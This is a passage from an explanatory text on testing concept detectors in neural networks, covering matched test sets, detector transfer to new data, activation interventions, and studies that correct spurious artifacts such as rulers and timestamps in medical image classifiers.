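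These measures can't show that the new "beard" direction detects beards. The AUROC is calculated on the same portraits, in which beards are correlated with being male, so recognising men raises the score. Perpendicular directions may also be wrong, because a network can encode two concepts in directions that overlap, as in the earlier example with stripes along (1, 0) and brightness along (1, 1).

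Removing a concept is a better test. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network trained to recognise blond hair would rely on it. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the activations improved accuracy only slightly on images with timestamps and significantly reduced it on clean images. Removing the separated direction gave good accuracy on both. The correlation was artificial, but the result suggests the original direction contained more than the timestamp.

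### Building a matched test set

A matched test set removes the correlation between the concept and whatever usually appears with it. For two concepts, the analyst collects equal numbers of examples with both, only the first, only the second, and neither. For stripes and grassland, this means adding plain horses on grassland and striped deckchairs indoors to the usual zebras on grassland and plain sofas indoors.

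The analyst then calculates the AUROC separately within each setting. A detector that responds only to grassland may have an AUROC of 0.9 on ordinary photographs, but its AUROC will be close to 0.5 on photographs that all show grassland. Averaging over the settings can hide such a failure, so the analyst should also report the worst result.

Each accompanying yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations. Stripes and three such properties have 16 combinations, which requires 320 photographs at 20 each. A practical approach is to match only the properties that correlate most strongly with the concept. In text, the first property to match is often length, so *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reports each detector's AUROC with and without controlling for response length.

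Some combinations, such as bearded women, are so rare that the analyst may have to edit or generate images.

### A change of data

A detector may depend on features of one collection, such as its cameras, writing style or typical subjects. Testing it on a second collection reveals this if people label the concept the same way in both.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to predict human-labelled concepts and then classify the image from those predictions. The test used 38,400 generated images of 33 bird species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. One model was 95.9% accurate for the relevant attributes on ordinary photographs but detected the new attribute in only 40.8% of the generated images. The best model reached 45.7%, while people reached 94.0%. Many models seem to recognise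 the species and then predict its usual attributes.

The drop from 95.9% to 40.8% exaggerates the loss, because the 95.9% counts correct answers for both present and absent attributes, while the 40.8% counts only present ones. One model had a detection rate of just 0.39% for the new attribute but still had 78.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The images are also artificial, unlike photographs, although people had little trouble with them. Likelihood scoring on a fixed network might do better or worse, since these models learned their concepts during training.

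Language-model probes also lose accuracy on new data. *U-Space* fitted five kinds of detector to 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and applied them unchanged to others, where good performance often disappeared. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) offers a way to analyse such losses. It compares the old probe's weights, $w_{\text{old}}$, with those of a probe trained on the new data, $w_{\text{new}}$:

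$$\frac{w_{\text{old}}^{\top}\Sigma\,w_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\left(w_{\text{old}}^{\top}\Sigma\,w_{\text{old}}\right)\left(w_{\text{new}}^{\top}\Sigma\,w_{\text{new}}\right)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Over 24 datasets, it had a nearly linear relationship with the old probe's AUROC there, with an $R^2$ above 0.93 in every condition. It does not remove the need for labels, because the analyst needs them to train the new probe.

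If both of a density model's likelihoods fall sharply on the second source, the activations are unfamiliar and the detector should abstain. If the AUROC stays high but the ratios are systematically too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If the AUROC falls, the analyst should fit new densities to the second source. If the new densities detect the concept, either the layer encodes it differently in that source or the first detector had learned something else.

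Generated images can also test labels for single neurons. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, proposed two labels for one neuron after looking at the photographs that activated it most, then generated new images of each concept. The neuron was active for 98% of the images of a curly, dense coat but only 26% of the images of small, round beards, so the second label was probably wrong.

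### Whether the network uses the concept

A detector can pass every check so far and still find a concept that has no effect on the network's output, because the later layers don't use it.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions from images that lacked a certain microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artifact. They then tested it on images in which the artifact occurred mostly with melanoma. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose as this correlation increased from 0.30 to 0.94. It reached 12% of the total importance across 18 artifacts and classes, more than twice an equal share. In simulated images, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 increased a probe's scores for irrelevant concepts 8- to 12-fold.

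Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the outcome at once, and reports how much remains unexplained. When concepts overlap, it credits the one that contributes most. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artifact in the last two layers of the same network. The artifact was visible in early layers because it was in the images, but it faded before the output. In networks trained on melanoma images with the artifact, its share of the output rose to as much as 43%. ICON still measures variation rather than cause and effect, so it is best for choosing which concepts to test directly.

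#### Altering the activations

The direct test changes the concept in an activation and runs the later layers again. If $v$ is the direction in which activations move when stripes appear, the effect on class $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = g_k\bigl(a(x)+t\,v\bigr) - g_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr),$$

where $t$ sets the size of the change. A positive $t$ adds stripes and a negative $t$ removes them. Unlike TCAV, this measures the size of the effect of a realistic change. If the detector uses averages over positions, the analyst can add the same 512 numbers at all 196 positions, which shifts the average by exactly that amount.

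Almost any large change to an activation affects the output, so the analyst should repeat the test with random directions of the same length and with directions for unrelated concepts. Suppose adding the "stripes" direction $v$ raises the "zebra" score by 3.0, while 100 random directions change it by at most 0.4. The network then probably uses information in the "stripes" direction. But if $v$ also encodes grassland, the effect may come from grassland.

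The result is unreliable if the altered activation is no longer typical of real inputs. A density model can detect this using the same limits as for abstaining. A small effect is also inconclusive, because the network may encode stripes in several directions and the analyst may have changed only one. Adding stripes to the photograph itself avoids both problems, but the edit may change other things.

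### Unwanted concepts in medical images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, combined detection, correction and retesting. They studied networks that classify skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Such networks can learn to rely on rulers, plasters or pacemakers that happen to appear alongside a diagnosis.

The researchers first looked for groups of images that a network classified in an unusual way, and experts judged whether the reason was medically valid. They then used examples of an unwanted concept to train a linear classifier on the hidden activations, and ranked other images by their scores. They measured the ranking by AUROC and by average precision, which combines the precision at every threshold. These classifiers generally did better than the best single neuron, but their performance depended on the layer.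 Pacemakers, for instance, were detectable near the output but not in earlier layers.

Some apparent false positives were caused by missing labels. For rulers and pacemakers, the highest-scoring images in the supposedly clean group did contain the object. Incomplete labels can therefore make a detector's measured precision too low. Correcting those labels and retraining the classifier also improves the detector.

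To test correction, Pahde and colleagues created networks with known faults by adding an artifact to images in only one class. The artifact was a microscope-like circle in skin images, a timestamp in digestive images and extra brightness in X-rays. They then measured accuracy on clean images and on images where every class had the artifact. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Network | Skin, clean | Skin, artifact | Digestive, clean | Digestive, artifact | X-ray, clean | X-ray, artifact |
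|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned to ignore the concept's direction | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Direction removed from every image | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Direction removed only under certain conditions, such as a detected artifact | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.28 when the researchers changed the images, which is strong evidence that the network used the artifact. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the direction needs no training, but removing it for every image also removed valid information. Removing it only when the detector found the artifact avoided that damage. An accurate detector was therefore useful, even though detection alone had not shown that the network used the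 artifact. The faults were artificial and the researchers knew exactly what they were, so correcting a naturally occurring bias may be harder.

### When detection is enough

Someone who wants to find mislabelled or biased data does not need to know whether the network uses the concept. A hospital that wants to label every X-ray that shows a pacemaker can use whatever information the layer contains, and people can check the results.

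Low precision is also less of a problem here. In the example with a concept in 1% of 10,000 inputs, checking all 1,080 detections would find 90 of the 100 positives, or one for every 12 images examined, compared with one for every 100 in a random search. A correlated concept can do more harm, because the images the detector misses may all be of one kind. If it has learned to associate pacemakers with older patients, it may miss pacemakers in younger ones, and reviewers won't notice unless they also check a random sample of the images with low scores.
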